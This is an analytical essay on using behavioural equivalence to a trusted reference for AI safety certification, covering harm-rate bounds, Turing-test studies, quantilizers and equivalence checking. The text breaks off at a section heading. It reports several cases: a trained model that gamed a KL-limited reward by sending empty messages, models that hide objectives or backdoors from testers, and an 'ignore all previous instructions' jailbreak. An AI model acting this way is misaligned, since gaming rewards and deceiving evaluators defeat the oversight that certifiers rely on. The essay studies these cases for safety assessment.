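# Behavioural equivalence as a standard for AI safety certification

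## The argument from a trusted reference

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same outputs to the same inputs, or the same probabilities of outputs, exactly or within a stated tolerance. To use this as a standard for AI safety certification, a developer compares the system it wants to deploy, the *candidate*, with one that people already trust, the *reference*. The reference may be a human, an earlier model or an original program. The developer argues that if nobody can tell the two apart by their behaviour, whoever accepted the reference should accept the candidate too. No regulator uses the argument under this name, but versions of it are in use. Vehicle law compares driverless cars with a competent and careful human driver, US regulators clear many medical devices by comparison with an earlier device, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a rule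 for models similar to a safe one.

Certification here means a decision to permit deployment based on stated evidence. A regulator, an outside auditor or a company's own release committee may make this decision. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes more formal certification as one of three layers: regulation sets minimum legal requirements, standards turn them into technical specifications, and certifiers independently check systems against the standards. In June 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in which independent verification organisations will assess AI systems against safety and governance objectives defined by the state. Such a body could accept a comparison with a trusted system as one kind of evidence.

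Written out, the argument runs:

1. The reference is acceptably safe.
2. Under test T, nobody can tell the candidate from the reference.
3. T covers everything that matters in deployment.
4. Therefore the candidate is acceptably safe.

Running T produces evidence only that the two systems behave alike under T. Evidence that the reference is safe has to come from the reference's own record, and running T gives no evidence that T covers the behaviour that matters.

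Suppose a retailer's customer-service model has handled a million conversations a day for a year, with few serious complaints. The vendor now offers a cheaper successor, and the retailer wants to switch without waiting another year to see what goes wrong.

### Four choices

Every version of the argument specifies a reference, a set of inputs, an observer with some level of access, and a tolerance. If the retailer changes any of these, it is making a different claim.

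When a vendor hosts the old model, its name may not refer to one fixed system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a public model name persists while weights, safety filters and serving infrastructure change. If the good record dates from spring and the comparison from autumn, the successor may match a different system from the one that produced the record. So the retailer has to use a specific version as the reference.

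Certification also has to compare the successor with the trusted model itself, not a copy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a short counterexample using KL divergence (the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two systems assign to an action). Suppose the trusted model never takes some action. A copy that learned from its logs cannot quite rule the action out, so it takes the action with a tiny probability. A successor identical to the copy then has infinite KL divergence from the trusted model, because the successor has a nonzero probability of taking that action.

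The inputs set the scope of the claim. If testers use the conversations logged in March, the retailer can say that the models behave alike on the kinds of things customers asked that month. Adding hostile prompts extends the claim to those prompts. If the successor will also be able to issue refunds, which the old model could not do, the old logs, however many there are, provide no evidence of how it will use that power.

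*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor designs inputs and sees only the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies between the two, and "outside-the-box" access covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. White-box access matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because it helps a tester find inputs on which two models behave differently. With queries alone, testers must guess what to try, because there are far too many possible inputs to cover. Casper and colleagues report, for example, that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. *From Transparency to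 Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, since it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum an auditor needs may not be enough for a rigorous audit.

The retailer still has to choose a tolerance. It might insist on no difference at all, allow one conversation in a thousand to differ, or allow complaints to rise by 5%. Developers often don't make this choice. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an original model, was equivalent to the original. None of them declared a numerical margin in advance, so readers have no standard for judging whether any of the claims failed.

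### Total variation distance and the harm rate

A tolerance needs a unit, and the one that makes the argument go through is total variation distance. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over outputs, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_{y}|P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no output in common. It also measures how well anyone could tell the two systems apart. If a fair coin toss decides which model handles a conversation and a tester reads the transcript, the best possible tester names the right model with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. At a distance of 0.001 that is 50.05%, barely better than guessing.

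Now score each conversation 1 if it contains a harm and 0 if it does not. For a customer who arrives with request $x$, let $P_x$ and $Q_x$ be the distributions over conversations that the reference and the candidate would produce, and let $U_x$ be the set of conversations that score 1. The two models do harm on this request with probabilities $P_x(U_x)$ and $Q_x(U_x)$. Since $U_x$ is one of the events over which the maximum runs,

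$$|Q_x(U_x)-P_x(U_x)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P_x,Q_x).$$

Averaging over requests, with the same distribution $D$ of requests for both models, gives

$$|H_{\text{cand}}-H_{\text{ref}}|\le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_x,Q_x)=\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is a model's overall harm rate. The candidate's harm rate is therefore at most the reference's plus $\varepsilon$. This is the step that carries safety from one system to the other.

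How reassuring the bound is depends on $\varepsilon$ and the number of conversations. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ per conversation and a million conversations a day, the bound allows up to 1,000 extra harms a day. If the old model harmed ten customers a day, its successor could harm 1,010 and still be within tolerance. A candidate that copied its predecessor in 999 of every 1,000 conversations and did something harmful in the other would come very close to that limit.

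Optimisation pushes towards such a candidate. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a flawed objective while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted policy. They prove that the agent takes an action more often than the trusted policy does only if that action is optimal for the flawed objective. When those actions are bad, the agent uses the entire permitted distance to take them more often, even if the trusted policy is perfect.

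A multiplicative tolerance avoids the problem. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a given copyrighted work, and require that no event be more than $2^k$ times as likely under the model as under the safe one. With $k=1$, the retailer's ten harms a day could become twenty at most, and an event that is impossible under the reference stays impossible. An additive bound treats a rise from one in a billion to 1% as nearly equal to a rise from 1% to 2%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, explain that the first rise should worry us far more, because people keep truly devastating events very rare.

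The multiplicative version requires a tester to estimate ratios for outputs that almost never appear, and its guarantee applies to only one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet the copyright definition and still let a user extract training data word for word with a fixed sequence of prompts that each recover $k$ bits.

### Why the standard attracts people

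The derivation does not depend on which conversations count as harmful. The bound holds for every choice of $U_x$ at once, so the retailer and its critics can use the same $\varepsilon$ even if they disagree about what "safe" means. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) value this feature in a related setting for "avoiding the challenge of comprehensively defining safety". Their algorithm draws on several models, some of which may be malicious. It tends to release an output only if enough of the models give it similar probability, and otherwise abstains. They prove that, for every possible set of unsafe outputs, the algorithm's risk is at most a chosen factor $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models.

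The alternative is an absolute standard, which somebody has to set. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that an authority fix an acceptable failure probability and that the developer then show statistically that the system meets it. The paper applies this procedure to an automatic emergency braking system, and observes that no major framework for regulating AI by risk specifies "acceptable risk" in numbers. Comparing a system with a reference avoids the need for such a number by relying on a judgement that people have already made, perhaps without quantifying it. Comparison also suits opaque systems, because evaluators can run two models side by side without explaining what their weights do.

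A system judged safe because it behaves like a trusted reference will share the reference's faults. If all the models in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues produce unsafe outputs for some prompt, the scheme does too. An equivalence test also fails a candidate that is much safer than its predecessor, because the two behave differently.

Behaviour can also support only some claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioural evidence for bounded claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability. They reject it as evidence that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test record as a model that never had one. This objection seems right for a system that can recognise tests, but much less pressing for one that cannot.

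### What "equivalent" can mean

The harm-rate bound requires a distance between output distributions. Developers often report something else, and the word "equivalent" covers at least five different relations.

*Identical outputs* is the strictest test: the same prompt must get the same reply every time. A hosted language model can fail this test when compared with itself. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, the same prompt can get different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round their sums, so the order of additions affects the result. That order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together, which varies with the load from other users. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, the number of GPUs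 and the GPU version can each change a model's responses significantly. In reasoning models, a rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different chain of thought. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of model compression, reruns the uncompressed model under other batch sizes and row orders to count how many answers flip when the model itself hasn't changed. Setting a tolerance below that rate makes little sense, because the uncompressed model would fail too.

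Two models with identical output distributions can give different replies to the same input, but each possible reply has the same probability under both. On inputs where the distributions match, the total variation distance between them is zero and the harm rates are exactly equal. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines models as behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation regime if they produce the same distribution over everything the evaluator can observe. He adds that equivalence under the regime does not imply equivalence outside it.

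*Indistinguishability to any efficient tester* weakens this by limiting the tester's computing power. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines it for predictors, programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes. A predictor passes if, for every tester in a chosen class, the probability that the tester answers "1" differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between real outcomes and outcomes drawn from the predictions. The paper's example is a medical board auditing a program that estimates five-year survival. The board may see only patient files with outcomes, or it may also see the program's predictions, query the program about patients it chooses, or read the code. Passing gets harder as access grows. Under plausible assumptions, a predictor that withstands queries or code inspection cannot stay polynomial in size relative to the testers and $1/\varepsilon$.

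If the class contains every conceivable tester, the definition again amounts to total variation distance. With only efficient testers, a predictor can pass even when it is far from the truth by that measure. Suppose the outcome is fixed as "yes" for half the population and "no" for the rest, and no efficient computation can work out who is in which half. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance passes, although its total variation distance from the truth is one half. The harm-rate bound then holds only for harms that an efficient tester could recognise, which excludes some harms. Kalai and colleagues cite hidden messages in ordinary-looking images and planted vulnerabilities in code, both of which can be provably undetectable from the output alone.

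*Equal benchmark scores* is weaker still, because a score is an average and opposite changes cancel. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their baselines. The two models scored exactly the same in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different items right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that up to 13.6% of answers flipped between original and compressed models, even though accuracy was almost unchanged. If both of the retailer's models resolve 91% of test tickets, they may still fail different customers with different problems.

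*Non-inferior outcomes* requires only that the candidate's rate of some bad outcome exceed the reference's by no more than a set margin. The candidate could pass even if it answered every customer differently from the reference.

On a fixed set of inputs, the first three are in order of strength, and each implies equal expected scores and non-inferior outcomes, within the tolerance, whenever an efficient program can do the scoring. Neither of those two implies the other, since a matching score on product knowledge doesn't determine the complaint rate, or vice versa. Non-inferiority requires the least similarity, but it can come closest to what the retailer cares about if someone can define the harm and observe enough conversations to measure it. Comparing behaviour was appealing largely because it avoided that work.

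### Test inputs and deployment inputs

The derivation averaged both harm rates over the same distribution of requests. In practice, testers measure $\varepsilon$ on the inputs they have, and customers' inputs in deployment may follow a different distribution. A lemma in *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning via Reward Function Trained in Advance* (2021) bounds the effect of this mismatch. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between test inputs and deployment inputs. The distance between the joint input-output distributions of the reference under test and the candidate in deployment is at most $\delta+\varepsilon$. The candidate's harm rate in deployment can therefore exceed the reference's harm rate under test by as much as $\delta+\varepsilon$.

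Suppose the retailer opens in a new country, and 2% of its conversations are now of a kind absent from the test logs, while the rest are unchanged. Then $\delta=0.02$, and the allowance rises from 1,000 extra harms a day to 21,000, because the tests on the old logs put no limit on harm in the new conversations. If deployment and test inputs have nothing in common, $\delta=1$ and the bound rules nothing out, since a harm rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

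A chat model's replies also affect the inputs it receives later. Testers can conveniently compare two models by replaying logged conversations and looking only at the next reply, but this measures the gap on histories that the old model helped to write. If the successor asks a slightly different question once live, the customer answers that question, and a few turns later the conversation may resemble nothing in the logs. The imitation-learning paper by Cohen and colleagues cites a 2010 result of Ross and Bagnell on this effect. An imitator that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ per step on the demonstrator's histories has an error bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps when it acts on its own. For 20 turns and a per-turn rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.4, compared with 0.02 from simple addition. So the retailer's 0.001 is a true per-conversation figure only if testers let the successor run whole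 conversations.

In *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, Liu uses "bridge assumption" to mean a premise that links behaviour under test to behaviour in deployment, and gives one of several proofs that behaviour-only certification is impossible without one. The claim that T covers everything that matters is a bridge assumption, and passing T does not establish it. The retailer can make the claim more credible by sending a random 1% of live conversations to the successor, so that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same source, but doing so already deploys the successor to ten thousand customers a day.

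## A human as the reference: Turing's game and systems built to imitate people

The best-known indistinguishability test uses a human as its reference. Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did not propose it as a test of safety, but several of the arguments people have made about it over the past 75 years apply to any attempt to certify a machine by comparing it with a person.

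Turing starts from a party game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. The machine therefore only has to do as well as a human impostor. In most later versions, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

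The interrogator has a restricted kind of black-box access. Answers are typed so that the interrogator can't identify the players by voice, and the interrogator cannot see or touch them or ask for practical demonstrations. These restrictions suit Turing's aim of separating intellectual from physical abilities, but they suit safety less well, because the retailer from the previous section could ask a candidate how it would handle a suspicious refund but could not give it one to process.

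Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. People often treat the 70% as his pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a forecast, separate from his criterion.

If interrogators reliably pick out the machine, it certainly behaves differently from the person, but if they do no better than chance, a more skilled interrogator might still tell the two apart. The harm-rate bound needs an upper limit on the total variation distance between candidate and reference, and the failure of particular judges to distinguish them doesn't establish one.

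### Five-minute conversations

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party game with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then judged after five minutes which was human. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B were tested with two prompts. The minimal prompt instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied background such as recent news. The other added a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as baselines.

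Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the AI system as the human this often:

| AI system | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona comfortably passed by Turing's rule, as interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of games. That rate is nevertheless evidence against behavioural equivalence. If the model had behaved just like the people it played against, interrogators would have chosen it about half the time. Someone who reversed every verdict would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of these games, nearly as often as the interrogators identified ELIZA (77%).

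LLaMa with the persona came closer to winning half its games. Among the students it won 49 of 108, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 55%. This did not differ significantly from 50%, but the equality test used assumes no difference and checks for evidence of one. The figures are also consistent with interrogators spotting LLaMa 60% of the time. Jones and Bergen recognised the difficulty of confirming a null result and included ELIZA to check that interrogators were not simply guessing. That check is evidence that the game can expose a crude chatbot, but it provides little information about how small a difference the game could detect.

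The conversations also covered little that a safety certifier would care about. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, but few did. A certifier would want to spend most of the session on those messages.

The result also depends on the model's prompt. GPT-4.5 passed when prompted to act as a laconic teenager, a persona the retailer would be unlikely to deploy, and it lost most of its games with the minimal prompt. Jones and Bergen describe the test more narrowly, as a measure of a model's ability to deceive people. That ability could be useful for fraud, so a pass can be a reason for concern to a safety assessor.

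Later studies changed the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a model in Finnish, on the expectation that the language and culture would expose the machine. In 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still be 60%. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants saw real and simulated group discussions side by side and picked the real one 61% of the time. *Human or Machine?* (2026) used speech, whereas Turing had the answers typed to hide the voice. Human judges classified 73% of the spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. A developer who automates the judging might therefore pass a system that people would recognise as a machine.

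### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that a machine could give sensible answers to every question a judge could ask and still might have no intelligence at all. A person can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Imagine that a huge team of programmers lists all of those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with all the lines so far and prints the next one. Such a machine could pass any one-hour test, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

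The example has less force for safety. If the list reproduces Aunt Bertha's replies to every possible conversation, a customer gets the same advice, good or bad, from the machine as from her. The harm-rate bound therefore holds regardless of how each produces the replies. The retailer could ignore whether the machine understands anything, although that question matters a great deal to the philosophy of mind.

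The mechanism matters once a test covers only some of the inputs, as every practical test does. The machine has nothing stored for the sixty-first minute, whereas Aunt Bertha would carry on much as before. An hour with her is decent evidence about the next hour because we know something about how people work, but the same transcript from the machine is no evidence about it. Two identical test records can therefore justify different predictions, depending on what produced them. In another of Block's examples, a man plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. A customer-service system that secretly forwarded hard questions to a human would pass its test in the same way, and would fail when no human was available.

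The usual objection to Block, which he raises himself, is that nobody could build the machine. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That seems fair as philosophy, but a certifier deals with machines that someone can build. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the relevant point that the resources a lookup table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

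In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how soon that growth makes the table too large to store. He puts a generous upper limit on the storage capacity of the universe at $10^{200}$ bits. English carries about five bits of information per word, so a table of that size could cover only roughly 140 words of conversation, which take less than a minute to say. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber refined the figure to 37 seconds, and to 27 after allowing for the time signals need to cross a store that large. A store one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover under six seconds of conversation.

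This rules out the pure lookup table but not a hybrid that combines memorised answers with general rules, which Block himself suggests. Against the hybrid, Shieber relies on sampling. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible conversations, and a tester draws $k$ conversations at random. The chance that the machine does well on more than three quarters of those $k$ is below $e^{-k/16}$, or about 1 in 500 for $k=100$.

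A hundred conversations can establish a system's general ability to converse sensibly, but safety claims usually concern much rarer events. To conclude with 95% confidence that a system causes a catastrophe in fewer than one conversation in a million, a tester needs about three million randomly drawn conversations without a catastrophe.

Shieber also warns that the evidence from such a test convinces only the person who chose the questions, a point that seems more useful for certification than for philosophy. If a developer keeps to topics that the system handles well, an outsider cannot tell the transcript from one of a fair test. A regulator therefore learns less from a folder of successful conversations than from asking the questions directly.

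### The moral Turing test

In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a version of Turing's game that is closer to safety. In their moral Turing test, the judge tries to tell a machine from a person by what each says about right and wrong. They saw that a machine might fail by giving better answers than the person, so they added a comparative version in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. In the terms used earlier, the first version tests equivalence and the second tests non-inferiority.

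Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried modified forms of both. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates why certain acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. Raters picked the best student answer for each of ten acts, and GPT-4 supplied one answer for each. Then 286 US adults compared the ten pairs without knowing that a computer had written any of the answers. They judged GPT-4's answers more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but no more compassionate. Only seven people guessed unprompted that some of the answers came from a machine.

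The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Depending on the pair, 58% to 82% of participants chose correctly, and 80% of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4's ten answers had passed the comparative test but failed this identification test.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified the machine because its answers were better. That is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of quality from that of other differences. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the human answers, and 70% of participants mentioned length as a difference. The same share mentioned word choice. Participants also judged only short written explanations and couldn't ask follow-up questions. A system can explain well why robbery is wrong and still act badly when it has a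 customer's card details.

That gap between moral talk and moral conduct is close to what Arnold and Scheutz (2016) criticise in *Against the moral Turing test*. They argue that a test based on imitation is open to deception and can reward poor reasoning. They would prefer to verify systems designed for transparency, which explicitly represent the norms behind each decision, so that an assessor could check those norms directly. Large language models have no explicit list of norms to check, so adopting this standard would mean building a different kind of system or finding a way to read norms out of the weights.

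A machine in Turing's game can be penalised for outperforming a human, as one of his sample exchanges from 1950 already showed. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Jones and Bergen delayed each message by around 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing, and their persona prompt told the model that it had no expansive knowledge of the world. Interrogators tended to be right when they identified the human by what the person did not know.

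If a regulator required a program that calculates drug doses to be indistinguishable from a person in this way, the developer would have to add human mistakes to it. The comparative version avoids this problem, but it needs someone who can tell which answer is better. That is easy for arithmetic, but for moral advice, Aharoni and colleagues worry that people who find a machine's answers superior may accept harmful guidance uncritically.

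### Systems that stay close to a human demonstrator

The tests described so far compare a finished system with a person. A developer can also limit in advance how far a system may depart from what a person would do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design of this kind, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her proposal, gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market. If the system only maximises winnings, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

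A quantilizer uses a distribution $P$ over the actions a trusted person might take and a possibly flawed score for how good each action is. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability in $P$, and samples from those in proportion to $P$. With $q=0.01$, it acts as the person would in the 1% of cases where their action scores highest.

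Call the resulting distribution $Q$. Each action that survives the cut becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other action has probability zero, so $Q(a)\le P(a)/q$ for every action $a$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the person's. If the person would cause a catastrophe once in a million actions and $q=0.01$, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 actions. It reaches that limit only if every catastrophic action scores in the top 1%, which could happen because an action that crashes the market may also make the most money. As with the harm-rate bound, nobody has to define the catastrophe in advance.

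This is the multiplicative kind of tolerance from the previous section. The total variation distance between the quantilizer and the person is $1-q$, here 0.99, so an ideal observer who knew both distributions could tell them apart 99.5% of the time from a single action. The quantilizer would fail any Turing-style test against such an observer, but it still has a proven limit on harm, which shows how little safety depends on being hard to tell apart from a person.

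The guarantee weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Suppose a disastrous plan has three steps, and the person would take each one with probability 1% after taking the previous steps. The person would then complete the plan in one of every million attempts, on average. With $q=0.01$ at every step, the quantilizer may take each step with certainty and therefore complete the plan. To keep the original bound, the developer has to rank complete plans, which are much harder to list and score.

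A developer also rarely knows $P$, and usually has only a model trained on records of what people did. Language model training often uses such a model. The developer first trains a predictor of human text, then trains further for reward while penalising KL divergence from the predictor. Cohen and colleagues' counterexample in the previous section showed that closeness to a copy need not mean closeness to the original. They also explain how an optimiser could exploit the difference.

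Their argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every program that might describe the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One program describes the careful person in the records. Another describes somebody who behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The second program is longer, so it gets less weight, but the predictor cannot rule it out because both programs fit the records perfectly.

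If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first. A system trained for reward can wait for the new event and then switch to the second program, which adds about 20 bits of KL divergence once. Spread over a million later actions, that averages 0.00002 bits per action, even if the real person would never have taken any of them. More records help very slowly, because there is nearly always another simple event that hasn't happened yet.

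Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a second copy, which they trained further, played a teacher that was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) per conversation. The teacher learned to send empty messages, which led the student to send empty replies. These counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its permitted divergence early in the conversation, and further empty messages then added almost none.

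An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly ignore a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." When they made conversations longer but kept the total allowance the same, the average divergence per word fell, yet the teacher was silent at least as often. An auditor who looked only at the average would have judged the longer conversations safer.

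The experiment produced only a rude teacher, and the theorem concerns a predictor that no computer can run, so I would not infer from either that today's training methods fail in this way at scale. They do undermine the inference that a system close to a model of people, on average, does only what people would do. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true description is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person, so a system that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the person. So far there is no practical way to build such an imitator, and it would need a human available to answer its questions.

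### One good employee and a million conversations

A perfect imitation of a person is only as safe as that person would be in the imitator's circumstances. Cohen and colleagues assume only that their demonstrators avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, a much weaker assumption than trusting them in general. A certifier has to decide which human qualifies as the reference. Jones and Bergen compared their models with students and online workers, while Aharoni and colleagues used the best answers from one philosophy course. In vehicle law, the reference is an idealised competent and careful driver.

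Suppose the retailer picks an excellent employee, who handles 50 conversations a day and makes a serious mistake once in 100,000. At 250 working days a year, the employee makes one such mistake every eight years. A model with the same error rate that handles a million conversations a day makes ten serious mistakes a day. A team of 20,000 equally good employees would make just as many, so in that sense the model is no worse than people. But the manager came to trust the employee by watching one person go years without trouble, and nobody had to decide whether ten mistakes a day was acceptable.

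Copies also fail together. If one employee in a hundred would fall for a certain trick, a fraudster who tries it on all 20,000 staff succeeds with about 200 of them. If the retailer replaces everyone with copies of one employee chosen at random, the trick has a 99% chance of working on none of the copies and a 1% chance of working on all of them. The expected number of successes is 200 in both cases, so a comparison of average error rates would show no difference. But the retailer might be able to survive 200 successful frauds every year and still be ruined by 20,000 at once.

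Speed matters because a person's good record depends partly on other people catching their mistakes. If a supervisor takes an hour to notice that an employee has misunderstood the refund policy, about six customers are affected. With the same misunderstanding, the model would talk to more than 40,000 customers in that hour. To do as little harm as the employee, the model would have to make fewer mistakes, or the retailer would have to notice them thousands of times faster. Jones and Bergen's typing delays made their models look human by removing this difference in speed, but a company that bought a model for its speed would switch the delays off.

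The last difficulty is the range of tasks. We trust a pharmacist about medicines and an accountant about tax, on separate evidence, and would not let either do the other's job. A general model may do both jobs in one conversation, and then write the program that files the tax return. A certifier could compare it with the pharmacist on medicines and with the accountant on tax, but there may be no person with a record of doing all these tasks to compare it with.

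## Proving that two programs, or two neural networks, do the same thing

For circuits and many short programs, a computer can prove that two designs give the same output on every possible input, whereas a judge in Turing's game sees a few minutes of conversation and has to guess about the rest. Chip designers call such proofs *equivalence checking*, and they are the strongest form of the argument from a trusted reference.

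Suppose engineers want to replace a circuit they have tested and reviewed for years with a smaller one that does the same job. A checking tool connects both circuits to the same inputs and compares each pair of outputs with a gate that gives 1 when they differ. A final gate gives 1 if any pair differs. The tool then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for an input that makes the final gate give 1. The circuits disagree on any such input, and they are equivalent if the solver proves that none exists. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the same kind of search for neural networks, and contrasts a proof, which covers every input in a stated set, with a test, which checks only one.

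A circuit with 64 input wires has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible inputs, so the solver can't try them one by one. It analyses the formula instead, which can still take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice the two circuits are usually versions of one design and share many internal signals. Once the tool has proved that a signal in one circuit always equals a signal in the other, it can treat them as a single signal when comparing the signals that depend on them.

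Circuits with memory need one more step, because their outputs depend on earlier inputs. The tool pairs up the memory cells of the two designs and proves that whenever the paired cells match, the same input produces the same output and leaves the cells matching. By induction, two circuits whose cells match at the start will agree for as long as they run. An hour's conversation with Block's machine, by contrast, gave no evidence about what it would do after that hour.

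### An example with 8-bit numbers

Suppose a programmer wants to simplify the expression (x\*2)/2 to x. The program stores every result as an unsigned 8-bit number, which can hold 0 to 255. Larger results wrap round, so 256 becomes 0 and 257 becomes 1. For x = 100, doubling gives 200 and halving gives 100 again. For x = 200, doubling gives 400, which wraps round to 144, and halving gives 72 instead of 200.

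If the programmer draws tests only from 0 to 127, they all pass, however many there are. A solver instead works with the bits of x, written $x_7x_6\ldots x_0$, where $x_7$ is worth 128. Doubling moves every bit one place to the left and loses $x_7$. Halving moves the bits back and puts a 0 at the top. The result is x with its top bit set to 0, so the two expressions differ exactly when $x_7=1$, that is, for every x from 128 to 255. The solver returns one of these values, such as 200.

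The programmer can now add the condition that x is below 128, so that $x_7=0$. A counterexample would need a top bit that is both 0 and 1, so the solver reports that none exists. This proves the simplification correct on that range. The programmer could safely use it for people's ages but not for pixel brightness, which runs up to 255.

With only 256 inputs, a tester could try them all, and random tests over the full range would soon find this bug because half of all inputs trigger it. Neither method works when there are many inputs and failures are rare. If two programs take a 32-bit number and differ on a single value, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that value.

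### Checking each translation instead of the translator

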